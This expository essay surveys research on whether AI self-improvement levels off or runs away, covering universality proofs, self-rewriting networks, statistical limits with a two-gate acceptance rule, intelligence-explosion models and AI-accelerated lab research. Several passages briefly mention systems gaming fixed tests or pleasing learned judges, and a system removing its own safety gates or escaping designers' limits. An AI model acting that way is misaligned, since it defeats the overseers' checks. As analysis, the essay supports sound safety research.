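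The difficulty can arise within one system. In OpenCog, the architecture Goertzel was working on, programmers could write the inference process in C++ or as a "schema", a small program in a language that the system could learn to modify. OpenCog could not yet edit its own C++, but Goertzel asked whether editing the C++ would be fundamentally different from editing the schema, and answered "Not really."

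He therefore proposed to treat self-programming as a matter of degree:

self-programming of x = amount learned about x × how critical x is to intelligence

Here x is any feature of the system, such as a stored fact or a piece of code. A change to x counts as learning only if it coincides with a rise in the system's intelligence. A feature is critical to the extent that changes in it help predict changes in intelligence.

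Suppose, with invented scores, that the algebra program learns many new identities (0.9) that each matter little (0.1). Multiplying the scores gives 0.09. A smaller improvement (0.4) in how it chooses exercises matters more (0.6) and gives 0.24. Renaming a variable in its source code gives zero, because the program has learned nothing.

Goertzel's measure handles the program's choice of exercises well. That choice counted as bounded only because the designers had left it open, but the measure gives the same gain the same score wherever the choice is stored. But the measure doesn't suit anyone worried about a system escaping its designers' limits, because it ignores whether the designers meant to allow a change and gives no weight to harmful changes. If the algebra program deletes the step that checks its answers, it has altered a critical part of itself and become less intelligent, so the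 score is zero.

Goertzel ended up unsure whether self-programming was an important idea. He pointed out that a system might invent processes that became more central to its thinking than the ones its designers wrote, and its designers might not notice. He was more confident that a system should learn to recognise its own critical parts, so that it could back itself up before changing them.

A stricter view counts only deliberate redesign, which means understanding the architecture of one's own mind and improving it on purpose. By this standard, a toddler who grows up to be an engineer has not modified herself, because her brain developed along a preset course while she learned. This separates growth from redesign, but understanding and purpose don't reliably show what has changed. A student who deliberately adopts a better way to study meets both conditions without altering any mechanism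 in her brain. In the STOP experiments, GPT-3.5 did alter the code of its improver, but with so little understanding that the improver got worse.

Whether an improvement counts as bounded or unrestricted therefore depends on the system's design. Engineers can use the distinction to identify which parts of a system can change, which helps with testing and control. They cannot use it to determine how far the system will improve, because the same improvement can be bounded in one design and unrestricted in another.

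### More states need more hardware

Nine years earlier, Goertzel (2002) argued in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* that any finite system will eventually hit a ceiling unless it modifies its basic components. He compared a person who learns a new way of thinking with one who gets a brain chip that can multiply a ten-digit number by a nine-digit one in a tenth of a second. The chip would make possible a huge range of mental states that the brain could not otherwise reach. However, he was not sure whether the chip differed from a new skill in kind or only in degree.

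A fixed architecture does put a ceiling on improvement, because a memory of n bits has only 2ⁿ possible states, and for any given task one of them must be at least as good as all the others. But a program that rewrites its source code has the same ceiling, because the new code has to fit in the same memory, and only more hardware raises it. The ceiling may be too high to matter, since a memory of 1,000 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

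### What a fixed machine can run

With enough memory, a fixed machine can run any program. Turing proved this in the 1930s with imaginary machines, each of which reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, which means they can imitate any other if the tape contains a description of it.

A universal machine can be tiny. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, uses one with 15 internal states and two symbols. In state A, for example, if the machine reads a 0, it leaves it unchanged, moves one step right and enters state B. If it reads a 1, it also moves right but stays in state A. The whole machine consists of thirty such rules, and with enough tape and time it can run any program a supercomputer can.

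Schuurmans showed that a language model with frozen weights can take the place of the table. A model that reads only a limited amount of text is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states, so some computations are beyond it. He connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to an external memory that could grow:

1. A simple program fetches the current instruction from memory and fills in the symbol at the current place on the tape.
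2. The model reads the instruction and writes out which symbol to store, which way to move and which instruction comes next.
3. Another simple program copies these into memory, and the cycle repeats.

The simulation needs only a limited set of prompts, so Schuurmans could check that the model handled each one correctly.

The helper programs did some of the computation, which weakened the result. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed them by appending the model's output to its own text and moving its context window along, so the text served as the memory. They turned the universal machine into 2,027 rules for replacing symbols. With a single fixed prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly, again with no change to its weights.

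If the algebra program's architecture includes an interpreter that runs whatever programs are in its store, the algebra program could store a new learning routine and use it in place of the old one. This would change how it learns (depth 4) by changing only its stored content. A system can sometimes change how it learns without changing its architecture, then, which is the best reason to doubt that a fixed architecture limits what a system can become.

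However, the 15-state machine is also universal, and nobody expects it to improve itself. Universality describes what a machine can do once someone gives it the right program.

### A limit that rewriting does not remove

Some limits apply to every program, however much memory and time it has. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that predict the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. Given any such program, he runs it and writes down the opposite of each prediction, which produces a sequence that the program gets wrong every time.

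Suppose a program first guesses 0 and after that guesses that the last bit will repeat. If each bit is the opposite of the program's guess, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. The program gets every bit wrong, even though a child could continue the sequence. A better program would detect the alternation, but the same method produces another sequence that it would always get wrong.

The sequence that a prediction program fails to learn is never much more complex than the program itself, because running the program and reversing each guess generates the sequence. Legg concludes that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

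This ceiling applies equally to fixed programs and to programs that rewrite themselves. If a program's rewrites depend only on the sequence so far, its original code determines every later version, so the whole series counts as one predictor about as complex as the original. To get past the limit, the program needs information from elsewhere, such as other data or human help.

The limit may not matter in practice. Legg designed his sequences to defeat a particular program, and most things in the world aren't designed to do that. He also shows that a simple program can learn some sequences far more complex than itself, such as a long random string that repeats forever.

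### Networks that rewrite their own weights

In most neural networks, an external rule such as gradient descent changes the weights. Ren and colleagues describe a self-referential network, proposed by Schmidhuber in 1993, that receives its errors or rewards as input and learns to change its own weights. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) explains a later design in which one table of weights both produces the network's behaviour and rewrites itself. At each step, the table generates an address for the part to change, a query that retrieves the new value, and a learning rate.

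*Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, by Louis Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber, proves that anything a network can learn by rewriting its own weights, a larger network can learn with its weights frozen. The larger network keeps the smaller one's weights in its memory. At each step, it computes what the smaller network would do, including how it would change its weights, and stores the new values. The two networks therefore give the same outputs.

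This applies the universality argument to a neural network, but the frozen network has to be large. A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights, and the frozen network needs enough memory to hold all of them.

The two kinds of network do differ in how they can get started. The frozen network needs weights that make it a good imitator, and normally a training method designed by people has to find them. Kirsch and Schmidhuber wanted to do without such a method. If nothing outside the network adjusts its weights, a frozen network is stuck with the ones it started with, but a self-rewriting network can change them all. Their procedure is simple:

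1. Start with a self-rewriting network that has random weights.
2. Run it on a task and let it change itself as it goes.
3. Add the new version to a collection.
4. Choose a version to run next, favouring those that earn more reward, and repeat.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber first tested the procedure on a choice between two levers, one that always gave a reward and one that never did. After about 40 rounds, it found a network that always chose the rewarding lever. Hill climbing, which makes random changes and keeps the best result, did just as well. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-rewriting networks improved faster than hill climbing and kept the pole up for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that the procedure was selecting networks that were good at rewriting themselves as well as at balancing.

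In a third test, the lever that gave the reward changed at random times. Only the networks that received the reward as input learned to switch levers.

These are toy tasks, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber call their evaluation minimalistic. They also leave open whether their procedure is itself a simple outer loop. For this question it probably is, because people wrote the rule that favours better versions and no network can change that rule.

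*Nested Learning* (2025) continues this line of work with memory modules that generate their own learning targets, and argues that a model which must keep learning should learn how to modify itself. Self-modification may well make training easier, but Kirsch and Schmidhuber's proof implies that a large enough frozen network could represent the same behaviour.

### Possible to run, hard to find

Even if a fixed architecture can run a better learning method, the system still has to find it. Suppose the algebra program could use a better learning routine that is 200 characters long, written in an alphabet of 50 symbols. There are about 10³⁴⁰ strings of that length. A computer testing a billion a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 10²⁶. To find the routine, the program therefore needs some sign that it is getting closer.

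*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) objects to arguments from universality. Researchers have known since the 1990s that recurrent networks are universal, but gradient descent needs a usable signal at every stage, and in recurrent networks the signal often fades. So the networks that training can reach may not be universal.

Abbe and Sandon's *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows how much can depend on the starting point. One of its examples is the kind of puzzle that STOP practised on, in which a label depends on whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The labels for any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess at the subset that is wrong by only one bit therefore does no better than a coin toss, so the learner can't tell that it is close.

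Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent cannot learn such patterns efficiently, whatever its initial weights, if it averages over very large batches of examples and there is a little noise. With a suitable network and initial weights, gradient descent that uses one example at a time can learn these patterns and anything else that an efficient algorithm can learn, because training then simulates that algorithm.

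A network with a fixed learning rule can thus imitate other learning algorithms, as the universality argument suggests. But someone has to construct the starting network, and in this proof they must already have the algorithm it will imitate. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to do this. They argue that nobody can prove general limits on deep learning without further assumptions about how the network is initialized and trained.

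Something similar happens with transformers. A transformer that writes out a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine if a person sets its weights by hand. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) reports a proof by Kraus and colleagues that such a model can learn much less if what it learns from short problems has to carry over to longer ones. With a finite set of symbols and the standard way of encoding their positions, it can learn only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input is. Computer scientists generally believe, but have not proved, that evaluating a deeply nested formula is not in this class.

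*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes ways around the problem, such as adding special symbols to the text as signposts. It also cites earlier work that succeeded by changing how the network encodes positions. Researchers still don't know how gradient descent can reliably learn to reason over longer inputs.

In this case the fixed architecture puts a ceiling on what the system can learn, even though it could run programs that it can't learn. A small change to the design raises that ceiling. Making good programs easier to find is a better reason to change an architecture than the idea that a fixed one cannot represent enough. Lenat's new language, for example, made good heuristics easier for Eurisko to find. So far people have made most of these changes, and a system that made its own would first have to work out which part of its design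 was limiting its learning.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Critics of self-improving machines use the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the idea that a learning system could keep improving itself without limit. Hall reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2007. He calls this ability "universality", by analogy with universal computers, but it is a much stronger property because the learner has to keep finding good programs, not just run them.

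Hall also distinguishes this ability from speed and from the ability to build an equal. A human-level program running a thousand times faster could read a book in a second, but it might never understand anything the slower version couldn't. People might also build a machine as intelligent as themselves without being able to build a better one.

The first argument against unlimited learning is that animals such as crows, dolphins and chimpanzees learn only up to a point. Chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they try. People also settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world after learning in set phases.

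These examples show that a mind can learn well and still have a ceiling. They are weak evidence that every mind has one, because they come from a few species that evolved to survive, not to improve themselves. Hall responds that people spread across the planet through technology while chimpanzees, with almost the same genes, did not. He thinks such a large difference in results requires a difference in kind. His argument is suggestive, but a modest difference in learning could also have large effects if each generation builds on what the last one learned.

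The second argument is from experience. Decades of attempts to build a self-improving program had ended with systems that stopped improving, including AM and Eurisko, which came closest to success. Automatic programming had almost disappeared as a field. Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers.

The argument from experience was reasonable in 2007 but is much weaker now. Language models turned out to be good at programming, and the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents produced useful rewrites of their own code. Past failures are a good guide only while new attempts resemble the old ones. Eurisko's rewrites of its control loops always produced bugs. The newer systems have got past that problem, though they do not show unlimited improvement.

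The third argument is about inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to generalize from a few examples. If the algebra program assumes that every solution is a whole number, it will learn quickly from exercises where that is true but never solve 2x = 1. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but narrower, so any learner fast enough to be useful must have limited generality.

This is the best of the three arguments, and Legg's sequences are an extreme case of it. But it only works if the bias stays the same. Hall replies that people's general ability to learn also has a bias, but experience has shaped it. Individuals often get the bias wrong, but a community can try many until somebody finds one that fits. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that even a learner that revises its bias can't be best at everything, but not that it must stop improving at the problems it meets.

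Hall argues the other side from evolution, starting with the same difficulty that stopped AM. As a search builds more complicated things, there are more possible changes to try and fewer of them are useful. Evolution should therefore have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall thinks there must be some way to keep the search manageable as complexity grows, which engineers might one day copy.

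Evolution is good evidence that a process without intelligence or foresight can keep producing new abilities for a very long time. But it had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so it doesn't show that anyone could do the same in a useful amount of time. It is also unclear whether evolution counts as a fixed architecture, because variation and selection have stayed the same throughout, but the ways genes build bodies have evolved.

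Hall finds the argument from the scientific community the most compelling. Each scientist has a limited memory, a limited lifespan and often a fixed way of thinking. Science has no obvious upper limit, because new people arrive and new paradigms replace old ones. Scientists have developed ideas, such as the universal computer, that have nothing to do with the conditions in which people evolved. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, so Hall concludes that unlimited learning is possible.

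He is too quick to infer "no limit" from "no obvious limit", since a few centuries of modern science cannot rule out a ceiling further on. But science does show that a system containing many minds need not have the same limit as a single mind. Science has improved through books, instruments, mathematics, better methods and new recruits, much as Schuurmans's language model could do more once it had an external memory.

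Whether science counts as a fixed architecture depends on what one includes in it. Scientists' brains have stayed much the same, but the scientific community has added telescopes and computers, which are new components of the kind Goertzel had in mind, and has changed its standards of evidence. Science is therefore better evidence that improvement can be unlimited than that it can be unlimited within a fixed architecture.

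### When growth costs the ability to learn

The more models of the world a system can reach, the more easily it can fit its data by accident. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, work out when self-modification destroys the usual guarantees that learning will succeed. They later revised the paper and renamed it *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

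The key quantity is capacity, measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples for which a family of models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. For the family of rules "yes if x is at least k", any single number can get either label, depending on k. With two numbers, such as 3 and 7, no k gives yes for the smaller and no for the larger, so the capacity is 1. If the label depends instead on whether a polynomial in x is positive, the capacity is one more than the polynomial's degree.

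A family with high capacity can fit almost any labels, including random ones, so a good fit proves little. For a family with capacity K and m examples, the standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|true error − error on the examples| ≤ c × √((K + log(1/δ)) / m)

where c is a constant. If c is 1 and δ is 5%, then a capacity of 10 and 1,000 examples give a margin of about 0.11. With a capacity of 1,000, the margin is about 1, which is useless because error rates can't differ by more than that.

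Ordinary learning theory assumes that the family of models stays fixed. Wang, Dorchen and Jin proved that a self-modifying system keeps the guarantees that hold for every possible source of data if and only if the set of all models it could reach has finite capacity.

The words "taken together" correct the first version of the paper, which required only that each reachable family stay below some capacity limit. But a system might hold just one formula at a time and be able to switch to any other. Each family would then have a capacity of zero, yet the system could match any data by switching formulas until one fitted.

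The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from a source that never changes. This is awkward for a theory of self-improvement, since a changing world is one of the main reasons to want a system that improves. The analysis also ignores computing time and mostly covers changes to one aspect of the system at a time. The system makes a change whenever it can prove an immediate gain, whereas a Gödel machine also takes into account the changes it might find by waiting.

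A system that rewrites its architecture still meets the condition, and keeps its guarantee, if it stays within a limited family of models. A fixed architecture fails the condition and loses the guarantee if it can run any program with unlimited memory, because the programs it can reach have infinite capacity. A better learning rule won't restore the guarantee. Any architecture that has the guarantee must therefore have some limit on what it can represent.

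Real computers always meet the condition because their memory is finite, but not in a helpful way. A gigabyte of memory has about eight billion bits, so the models it can hold have a capacity of at most eight billion. A useful guarantee based on that figure would require many billions of examples. The important quantity in practice is the capacity relative to the amount of data.

Too little memory can also prevent learning. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least k" have a capacity of only 1, but a learner with N possible states can end up with at most N different rules, so it can't learn every value of k, however many examples it sees. Wang, Dorchen and Jin's result is a precise case of the ceiling Goertzel described.

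To keep the guarantee, they propose a rule with two gates. A change must pass both:

1. The new model's error on a separate validation set must be lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the margin of error of the validation test, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having.
2. The new model must belong to a family, chosen in advance, whose capacity is no more than a set limit.

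Suppose ε is 3 percentage points, τ is 1 point and the old model gets 30% of the validation examples wrong. The new model must then get no more than 23% wrong. If each measurement is off by at most 3 points, the old model's true error is at least 27% and the new model's is at most 26%, so the improvement is real.

This rule also limits how many changes the system can make. If the true error starts at 30% and the best model in the permitted family has an error of 10%, the system can make at most 20 improvements of 1 point each. A higher capacity limit might allow more. The first version suggests raising the limit in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times as much data would allow ten times the capacity. The revised version adds that the guarantee then applies separately at each amount of data, not to the whole process at once.

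The first version also reported two small experiments, which the revised version leaves out. In one, a program learned from 150 examples, many of them mislabeled, and could keep raising the degree of a polynomial up to 30. Its final error on new examples was 40.9% when it accepted any increase in capacity that didn't raise the training error, and 35.0% when it used the two gates.

That difference shows the danger of judging changes by training error, but it does not show which gate prevented the harm. The capacity limit was 31, which is the capacity of a degree-30 polynomial in one variable. If the researchers measured capacity that way, the second gate never rejected a change, and the validation test alone prevented the harm.

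In the other experiment, the program had a fixed family of models and could only continue training. Stopping it early kept its error on new examples closer to its error on the training examples. But a program that has learned nothing also has a small gap between the two errors, so this is weak evidence that stopping early improved the program.

A system can still learn without the guarantee. The guarantee has to cover the worst possible source of data, and large neural networks often learn well with far more capacity than it allows. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge this objection and reply that the risk builds up over hundreds of changes. That is plausible, but an experiment with 150 examples and a polynomial can't establish it for large networks.

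The gates protect learning only if the system can't remove them. The revised paper requires that the rule for accepting changes never change, or that every permitted change to it keep the same limit on capacity. A system that follows the rule may rewrite its architecture, but the limit on capacity must stay fixed.

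## When does self-improvement level off, and when does it run away?

Wang, Dorchen and Jin's two gates limit the number of improvements in advance. Most self-improving systems have no such limit built in, so whether they level off depends on how each gain compares with the one before.

Suppose a system's first round of self-improvement raises its score by 10 points. If each later gain is half the last (5, then 2.5, then 1.25), the total gain never exceeds 20 points, twice the first gain. If each gain is 1.1 times the last, the total grows without limit, reaching about 159 points after ten rounds and 11,600 after fifty.

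It can be hard to tell early on whether a system's self-improvement will level off or run away. If two systems each gain 10 points in the first round, and then one's gains shrink by 10% a round while the other's grow by 10%, the first will have gained 27 points after three rounds and the second 33. An unreliable test could easily miss that difference, yet the first system will never gain more than 100 points in total.

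Self-improvement doesn't always level off when the gains shrink. If the gains are 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number, though it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 100. Rounds may also get quicker. If every round adds 10 points, and the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. No real system could do that, but the example shows that the speed of improvement depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it adds.

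### When capability feeds its own growth

For a system that improves continuously, the simplest model makes the rate of growth proportional to a power of its present capability, C:

rate of growth of C = k × Cʳ

The constant k sets the pace, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into growth. If k is 1 per year and C starts at 1, the model gives these times:

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
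|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. When r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and with r = 2 the formula reaches infinity after exactly a year. The formula must fail before then, because some limit it leaves out takes over.

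Even with r = 0.5, capability grows without limit. It goes from 1 to 2.25 in the first year and to 4 in the second, so the yearly gain rises from 1.25 to 1.75, but the percentage gain falls. In this model, runaway improvement means growing percentage gains, which require r above 1.

The formula needs an extra factor to produce a ceiling, such as (1 − C/L), where L is the most capability the available hardware can support. With r above 1, growth then runs away while C is far below L and levels off as C approaches L. The practical question is how much capability the system gains before growth levels off. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research group Forethought, therefore models both the strength of the feedback and the distance to the limits of software.

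### Estimating the feedback

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the number of computer chips stayed the same. Better AI would do more research, which would improve the software and make the AI better still.

Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to research. Take all the research effort that has ever gone into AI software, and ask how many times the software's efficiency doubles when that total doubles. Call the answer q. (Forethought calls it r, but it is a different number from the r in the table.)

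Suppose that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. If q is 1.5, by the time total effort has doubled, the supply of labour has grown by a factor of 2.8. The next doubling of effort needs twice as much work, so it takes 2/2.8, or 71%, of the time. If q is 0.75, the supply of labour has grown by a factor of only 1.7, and the next doubling takes 19% longer. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is q = 1. Since r = 2 − 1/q, q and r cross 1 together.

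Researchers estimate q by comparing past progress with past effort. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how long the computing needed for a given level of performance takes to halve, ranging from six to eight months. At eight months, efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year. If total research effort doubled once a year over the same period, q is 1.5 and the loop speeds up, but if effort doubled twice a year, q is 0.75 and the loop slows down.

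So the answer can depend on how one measures research effort, which is much harder to measure than efficiency. For example, one has to decide how to weigh a thousand new engineers against one brilliant researcher. Past researchers also had more computing power every year, so some of the progress that seems to come from their effort may come from the added computing power.

Eth and Davidson conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* builds on their work, and both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so they are not fully independent evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but highly uncertain. It criticizes weak data and models that leave out important factors, and recommends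 running experiments.

Later work has not narrowed the range much. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe economic models that they built with seven other economists. They break the feedback into separate effects and find that the most uncertain one is how much a more capable AI model speeds up algorithmic progress. They call their estimates a loose first draft.

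### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI researchers learn much by training models and observing the results, which takes chips as well as ideas. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on thinking and coding and 20 on waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the 20 days of waiting would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 5 times.

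OpenAI thinks that tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of its researchers' time, and that computing power could matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Eth and Davidson reply that the 20 days need not stay at 20. In their summary of the paper, they point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If each experiment needs half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. They think a similar workaround could shorten the other obvious delay, the months it takes to train a new model from scratch.

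This reply holds if small experiments predict how a method will behave in the largest models. If researchers have to test a method at full size, and full size means as large as the chips allow, then greater efficiency improves the model but does not make the test faster. These cases are hard to distinguish in past data because the numbers of researchers and chips grew together.

Whitfill and Cunningham list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

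### Where self-training stops

Researchers have measured much smaller loops more closely. Many of these loops rely on answers being easier to check than to produce. The algebra program has to find a method to solve x⁴ − 5x² + 4 = 0, but it can check that 2 is a solution just by calculating that 16 − 20 + 4 is 0. A system can therefore write many answers and, like STaR, train only on the ones that pass a check.

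The check also determines where the gains stop. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right. The checker rejects 48 of the wrong ones but accepts the other 12, which contain a kind of mistake it never detects. If the model learns to reproduce the mixture in the 52 accepted answers, it will be right 77% of the time. In the next round, the checker accepts every remaining mistake, so the model learns nothing new. A checker that caught half of those 12 wrong answers would have let the model reach 87%, which better training on the same accepted answers would not have done.

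The risk is greater when the model checks its own work. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method covered in Chen, Wang and Qu's survey, one model both writes and judges the answers. Both abilities can improve from round to round. But a writer and a judge with the same weights tend to miss the same mistakes, and if the reward depends on the model's confidence, the mistakes it is most confident about get the highest rewards. Unnoticed mistakes like the 12 in the example would then become more common instead of staying at the same share.

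The Mirror Loop study had models from three companies criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds, with no training or outside information. By the end, the amount that changed between rounds had fallen by 55%, and the models were mostly rewording their earlier text. A single outside check in the third round led to larger changes again. The study measured how much the text changed, not how good it was, but text that hardly changes cannot be improving much.

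Some self-improvement loops never start. On SkillsBench, which tests written instructions for agents ("skills"), skills written by people raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models gave no measurable improvement. Other researchers have since tried to improve ag  ents' own skills by letting the agents revise them based on test results.

A self-improvement loop can be unstable even when its results are checked reliably. Chen, Wang and Qu cite work by Lin on models that learned to write code and were rewarded only for correct code. The models' success rate rose and then collapsed during the same run, sometimes almost to zero, and the usual techniques for keeping a model close to its earlier version did not prevent the collapse. The checker was sound, so the fault probably lay in the training procedure.

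### Training on one's own output

Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose the rare parts of what they originally learned. Researchers call this model collapse, and it can happen without mistakes or a bad judge.

If one word in a hundred in a language is "heron", a model that writes a 100-word text, choosing each word with the right probability, has a 37% chance of never using it. In that case, a second model that learns the language from that text alone never sees the word, and neither it nor any later model will use it. If each model in turn writes 100 words for the next, the chance that "heron" has disappeared after ten rounds is more than 80%. Longer texts slow the loss, but rarer words are always at risk.

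In this example, adding a little real text in each round can bring the word back. Chen, Wang and Qu similarly conclude that real systems degrade in closed loops, as the theory predicts, but that developers don't need to run a completely closed loop. Nobody has worked out how much outside information is enough.

Self-improvement can also level off when a model invents its own exercises. In one kind of self-play, a challenger sets problems for a solver, and both improve. This works well when a program can check the answers, but the challenger may settle on a narrow range of problems that reliably earn it a reward. The solver then runs out of new things to learn, even though its score on those problems stays high.

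### Why the check matters so much

From results like these, Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that a self-improving system can learn from:

| Signal | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks every step of a proof | Covers few subjects |
| Result of running something | Software tests | Wrong code can pass, and systems eventually learn to game any fixed test |
| Learned judge | A language model that marks essays | Can't mark better than it understands, and the system may learn to please it |
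| The model's own confidence | Agreement among its own answers | Cheapest to produce and easiest to fool |

They find that the strength of self-improvement follows this ranking. The most impressive results come from the top two rows, including AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes programs and keeps those that score well. It has found faster routines for multiplying matrices, which Google uses in its own AI infrastructure. Much of the work on self-criticism has moved from the bottom row towards the top, because models often failed to improve their reasoning when they criticised it without outside help.

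The survey rightly calls this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. One person classified the papers, and three-quarters of them date from 2026, so few have had time to be replicated. Researchers also build more loops for code and maths because results there are easy to check, so those subjects would probably show more successes even if attempts in every subject were equally likely to succeed.

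Tan and colleagues make a bolder claim. They generalize their finding about where people build such loops into a law that self-improvement can enter only domains where results can be checked. In their view, a more capable model makes it more worthwhile to enter such a domain but does not make new domains accessible. They also propose reporting two numbers with every result, one for what the loop amplified and one for what it imported from outside. The second would be useful for systems like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training relied on a large supply of problems with known answers.

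The ranking doesn't cover whether the system is working on the right problem. An agent can have a perfect checker and still spend a year improving a benchmark score that no longer matters. Chen, Wang and Qu call this frame lock-in. They note that a closed loop can't detect it, because that requires a standard from outside the loop, which for now people usually supply.

### The laboratory as part of the loop

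The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents keep their language model fixed, but AI laboratories replace theirs every few months, and increasingly use the old models to build the new ones. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In the *Notes* of METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

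AI systems can also carry out some research from start to finish. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen Yueh-Han, a research fellow at Anthropic, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct misbehaviour in other models. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model with it, and kept the method if the score improved. The agents made progress on all ten benchmarks. Within six hours on average, their best method beat those proposed by experienced researchers. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But people supplied the benchmarks, and the value of the agents' work depends on how well those benchmarks measure good behaviour.

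OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of what agents can't yet do. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of this improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers gave them. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

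People still came up with most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). They said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

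Infobae also reports complaints from OpenAI researchers that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work, which people must check closely before using it at scale. One researcher, though, had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for much longer.

Agents can therefore speed up research without being able to lead it, and a laboratory needs both to make progress. If agents do the routine work, people can try more ideas, but the supply of good ideas may then limit progress, as the 20 days of waiting did in the earlier example.

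### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published the results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

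METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a great deal of uncertainty. On those figures, AI increased the pace by roughly 70% of its old level, and other causes increased it by about 20%.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people rather than working alone, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

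Staff who used the latest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave this estimate very little weight, because people answered casually in Slack polls and because a researcher who works faster may wait longer for chips or colleagues. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on how productive people feel.

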